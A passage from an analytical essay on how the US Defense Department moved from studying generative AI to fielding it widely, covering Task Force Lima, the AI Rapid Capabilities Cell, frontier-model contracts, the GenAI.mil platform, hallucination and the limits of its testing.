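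Martell replied that checking the output was extremely difficult. Breaking Defense reported that he was "totally on board, as long as there's a way to easily check the output", but very uncomfortable if there was not. He thought it was an open empirical question whether hallucination would ever go away.

Johnson's model partly supports Gaetz. The three timings came from fairly skilled users, and Johnson expected less skilled users to gain more. A novice has to learn a lot before doing a task alone, so H rises much more than V. If the model's answers were always acceptable, a novice who needs 30 minutes to write a script and 2 minutes to check one would work nearly 15 times faster with the model, compared with 9 times for Johnson's more skilled users.

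But this assumes that the novice can tell a good script from a bad one. Suppose again that 80% of the model's scripts are right, and that an expert accepts 10% of the wrong ones and a novice 60%. About 2% of the scripts the expert accepts are wrong, compared with 13% for the novice. The novice gains more speed but also accepts over five times as many errors. Gaetz and Martell could both have been describing the same people accurately, since the speed is obvious at once and the errors may be noticed only later.

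Whether a novice can check a model's output depends largely on whether checking takes the same knowledge as doing the task. A novice can run a script on test files to check that it sorts them correctly, or read the paragraph a chatbot cites to check that it supports the answer. But the novice probably won't know that a newer regulation has replaced that paragraph, or that the script will delete something important on another machine. Martell's condition is therefore a better rule than simply dividing users into experts and novices, and it would let novices use a model for quite a few jobs.

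Better models strengthen Gaetz's case. If 98% of the scripts are right and the novice still misses 60% of the wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted scripts are wrong, which is better than the expert's result with the weaker model. This assumes that the novice stays as alert as before, but people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them.

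## From studying generative AI to fielding it quickly

At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September 2024, Palmieri compared AI to electricity. She called it "an enabler of a bunch of different mission areas" and said the DoD had over 1,000 AI applications, worth about $1.5 billion, according to GovCIO's *DOD AI Deputy* (2024). She wanted good pipelines to move tools from research to operators because the department usually can't predict the next crisis. She said the tools "have to be tested and evaluated and trained" along the way.

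In July 2023 she had called hallucination a huge problem, so by this point she was putting more weight on delivery. The change was smaller than it may seem, because at Billington she was talking about all kinds of AI and still put testing and training before use. She also included testing, evaluation and guidelines in the "AI scaffolding" that her office was building for the rest of the department. GovCIO did not report her mentioning hallucination, but its article was short.

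The comparison with electricity fits her view that AI belongs in many missions, but it fits language models less well because their quality varies from task to task.

Palmieri had also become a little more willing to set central rules, at least for data. In 2023 she doubted that the DoD needed common guidance on buying AI. Now she said her office sometimes enforced technical architectures through contract language. It would buy the data platform separately from the applications and keep the platform open to every provider, so that local units could build on it.

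Between December 2024 and her departure in August 2025, a period that includes her last spell as acting head, Palmieri is not known to have commented publicly on generative AI or on the unit that replaced Task Force Lima. Her colleagues and successors made the public case for fielding the technology quickly.

### What the task force concluded

The CDAO published a summary of Task Force Lima's report on December 11, 2024. The task force had found widespread opportunities in military operations and administration, but said that units would have to experiment to realize them. It listed four technical problems: hallucination, models' inability to explain their answers, security vulnerabilities and limited methods of testing. It concluded that leaders should deploy generative AI only where it is well suited, and that users should understand a model's limits before they use it for anything critical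 to safety or security. Palmieri had demanded much the same of instructors at RAND.

The other obstacles were within the DoD. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power, and many depended on a few leaders with deep technical knowledge. The department's purchasing rules were written for hardware, which changes slowly, but developers keep updating AI models and testers have to keep retesting them. The process for approving software on military networks was also too slow for the security problems that generative AI brings.

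The task force recommended more pilots, with embedded test and evaluation teams and plain-language guidance for users on what the models could and could not do. The DoD would then expand the best pilots. The task force wanted the department to rely on commercial models and save its research money for military tasks those models could not handle. It also wanted the department to expand its secure chatbots, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT, to give curious staff an alternative to public ones.

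Finally, the CDAO recommended closing the task force as an independent unit and dividing its work among permanent offices. But the CDAO kept the lead on all eight lines of work, with the other offices as partners. One of those lines was to work with the DoD's operational test office to find better ways of testing generative AI.

Radha Plumb, who then headed the CDAO, said that the task force had made so much progress in 12 months that the department could move on to "actual execution". Ending early probably had a political reason too. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* noted that the original 18-month deadline fell in early 2025, after Plumb and the other Biden appointees would have left.

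### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

On the day of the closure, Plumb announced the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell (AI RCC). The CDAO would manage it, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the DoD, would help recruit companies and carry out the pilots. The cell had $100 million to start with, which Plumb divided as follows:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research grants for small and non-traditional companies | $40 million |
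| Four pilots of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), two for military operations and two for office work | $35 million |
| Four "sandboxes", or computing systems for testing, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | $20 million |
| Generative AI trials in the GIDE series | $5 million |

AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* reported that Plumb described a three-step process. The cell would try out a technology, assess whether it worked and whether people used it, and expand it across the DoD "if warranted". Asked when tools would reach the wider force, Plumb declined to give a date because that depended on how well the technology performed. In *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, Clark reported that Doug Beck, the Defense Innovation Unit's director, said the partnership would build in standards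 and requirements from the beginning.

The cell took its priorities from Task Force Lima but defined them much more broadly. The task force had collected some 230 specific use cases, while the AI RCC had 15 areas. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists eight for warfighting, such as "logistics" and "intelligence activities", and seven for management, such as "human resources". Nobody can set one acceptable error rate for all of logistics, because a draft packing list and an estimate of how much fuel a brigade has left need very different standards. The 15 areas were useful for dividing up money, but anyone who wanted acceptability criteria would still have had to write them for the tasks within each area.

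By June 2025 the cell's acting director, Jonathan Elliott, was saying that it existed to make sure the DoD "does not lag behind" industry's use of these tools, MeriTalk reported. He also said that people with a chatbot at their desks saw "massive productivity gains" in research and summarizing, but he gave no figures in that account. Johnson's model had predicted only a modest gain in summarizing if a person checks the result.

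### Contracts with the frontier companies

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps after a single request. Douglas Matty, who by then headed the CDAO, said that commercial products would speed up the use of AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The announcement quoted only Matty, though Palmieri was still his deputy.

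The CDAO did not say in the announcement what tests the models had passed or would have to pass. This omission matters more because the plans went beyond prototypes. In the same announcement, the CDAO described giving combatant commands and headquarters staff access to many of the latest models for general use, through an Army system run on Ask Sage.

The sharpest critic, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the DoD had taken with these contracts. Based on published evaluations, she thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She also criticized the DoD for recently halving its operational test office.

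Her example was Grok, xAI's model, which had just praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI changed its standing instructions. Any developer can alter a model's behavior this way, which is another reason to retest after every update. The incident is a weaker argument against commercial models in particular, because a purpose-built military model also has standing instructions that someone can change badly.

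Khlaaf accepted that research projects and experiments might not need full testing, which gives the DoD a partial defense. She replied that the CDAO had promised to use the models on "critical national security challenges". The strength of her case depends on how far the work had gone beyond experiment, which the announcement did not make clear.

The contracts also had the companies advise the DoD on the dangers of future models through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Khlaaf found this dubious too. It makes sense to ask developers, who know more than anyone else about what their next model may do. But they also want to sell it, and their forecasts cannot replace the independent assessment that Khlaaf called a core requirement for military systems.

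### A new chain of command

The CDAO moved under the research and engineering office, headed by Emil Michael, a month after the contracts. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed the department's transformation into an "AI-first enterprise" and implement the White House's AI Action Plan, published that July.

Michael said that good people had left the CDAO, which he had taken over, because it "wasn't moving to capability" and that he was struggling to replace them when private companies paid so well, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*. The departing chief, Matty, moved to a missile defense program in December 2025 after about eight months in the job. The CDAO had lost many senior leaders and technical staff that year. Task Force Lima had warned that the future of generative AI in the DoD depended on such people, who would also test it.

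### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the DoD launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's roughly three million staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. The War Department (2025) credited the launch to the AI RCC. Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed the whole workforce to introduce the site, and posters went up around the Pentagon, according to Joint Base San Antonio's website.

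Michael explained the approach by recalling the first touchscreen phones, which puzzled people used to keyboards. According to GovCIO's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*, Michael told reporters that with a new technology, "they need to see them first. They need to use them." Palmieri had wanted instructors to learn a tool's weaknesses first. Michael's approach works well for a touchscreen because the user sees at once that a tap has opened the wrong app, but a person can use a chatbot for months without learning which of its answers were false.

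The DoD offered free training, but use grew much faster. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's new head, told Congress that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had received training, about one for every 40 users. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, also said that the platform had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, some of which gave real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. He described them as "replacing static manuals". A manual may be slow to search, but it gives every reader the same text, and lawyers have reviewed it. The DoD would need a very demanding standard for an agent that gives legal guidance, and Stanley did not name one.

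GenAI.mil passed a million unique users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By February 2026, all but one of the services had made it their preferred AI platform, DefenseScoop reported. It had reached 1.7 million users by July, according to Edwards (2026), and in September it had more than two million in a single week, according to Graham (2026).

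These figures make the growth look more sudden than it was. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, put the starting point at 80,000 users in December 2025. But NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 users when the Air Force shut it down that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Many of GenAI.mil's early users had probably just lost access to another chatbot. The DoD had a year and a half of experience with a widely used tool before the launch, which weakens the charge that it gave staff a wholly untried technology.

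### What the DoD tested

The checks that the DoD described at the launch mostly concerned security. GenAI.mil's tools were approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and for Impact Level 5, the highest security level for cloud systems that hold such data. These approvals address one of the main worries of 2023, that staff would paste sensitive text into a company's public chatbot, but they do not show that the tools' answers are true.

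The War Department said that Gemini could retrieve relevant documents before answering and check its answers against Google Search, which would "ensure outputs are reliable" and greatly reduce the risk of hallucination. Retrieval helps, but "ensure" is too strong, since the model can still misstate the page it finds. The site carried a reminder to double-check its output. Constantin noted in June 2026 that the department had disclosed no error rates or accuracy figures for the platform.

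The DoD took longer to put some models on the platform. It began work on a military version of ChatGPT in February 2026 and released it on August 31, along with a version of Grok. A former official called the preparation "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI had expected the release in early July, so the DoD was willing to accept some delay for security.

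It is harder to tell whether task-specific criteria survived. The GenAI Toolkit was still on the AI RCC's web page after the DoD began to call itself the Department of War, so project leaders could still use it. The department may also set criteria in internal documents. But in public, officials described the choice between models as a matter of taste. One told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and that people could use whichever they preferred for a task. The maturity model would have based that choice on measured performance. Users can reasonably judge which model writes clearer emails, but their preferences are a poor guide to which one invents fewer regulations, because a user who doesn't notice the invented regulations has no reason to prefer the more accurate model.

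The DoD's best-known example of success has a similar gap. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers did in six weeks what traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). That is at least four times as fast, and an exercise is a sensible place to try it. But the article doesn't cover how the order compared in quality with one written the old way, or how many errors the reviewers found.

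### Is delay the greater risk?

DoD officials have consistently argued that moving slowly is also dangerous. Plumb warned in 2024 that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster and faster. When ChatGPT and Grok were added to GenAI.mil, an unnamed official said the department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy tools faster than its adversaries could adapt (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Graham reported that in September 2026 the DoD's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

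Stanley gave Congress a more practical version of the argument, saying that traditional programs kept users away from the engineers and too often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. He offered as a better example Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software to spot objects in drone video. Its engineers worked beside the analysts and rebuilt the tool around how the analysts made decisions.

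Maven is good evidence for putting engineers and users together, as the GIDE trials also did, but weaker evidence for GenAI.mil, which gave a general tool to everyone at once. Maven's team started with what Stanley called "a single, urgent tactical challenge" and spent years on it, so its history seems to better support starting with a use case.

A better defense of GenAI.mil is that staff would have used chatbots without it. They had been using public ones since 2022, and Task Force Lima itself wanted secure replacements for them. Even if a chatbot on a protected system hallucinates as often as a public one, it is safer because users aren't giving sensitive data to a public service. For drafting emails and filling in travel forms, that is probably reason enough to release a tool first and study its errors later.

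The argument is less convincing for legal guidance or operations orders. The threat from rivals is a reason to adopt tools that improve the DoD's work, but the number of users does not show that these tools do. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company EdgeRunner AI has deployed AI for the military, welcomed GenAI.mil but told DefenseScoop that adoption had to go "hand-in-hand with discipline and transparency". DefenseScoop had sent detailed questions to Michael's office, which did not answer by the deadline.

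Measuring accuracy need not take long, at least for office tasks. If a model answers 5% of a task's questions falsely and experts check a random sample of n answers, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n). A margin of one percentage point requires about 1,825 answers, or roughly 300 hours of work at ten minutes each. Testing ten tasks in each of the AI RCC's 15 areas would take about 22 people a year, and they would have to repeat much of it when a new model arrived. That is a small staff for a platform with two million weekly users, and most of the checking could happen while people used the tools for low-risk work. Operations orders would take far longer, since an expert may need days to judge one.

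Khlaaf's criticism and the DoD's case for speed are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem, if the department restricts the riskier uses until it has results. It has resisted restrictions from companies. Anthropic wanted contract terms to prevent the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the DoD demanded the right to use the models it bought for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled that the DoD's actions were "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported. The dispute was over who may limit a model's uses, so even perfect performance by the model would not have settled it.

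Officials from the DoD and OpenAI told Nextgov on background that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. But Stanley said in July 2026 that the DoD planned to deploy models at higher classification levels, according to Edwards. Secret networks carry more of the intelligence and planning work in which a false statement could do serious harm, and fewer people outside the department could see how well the models performed there.
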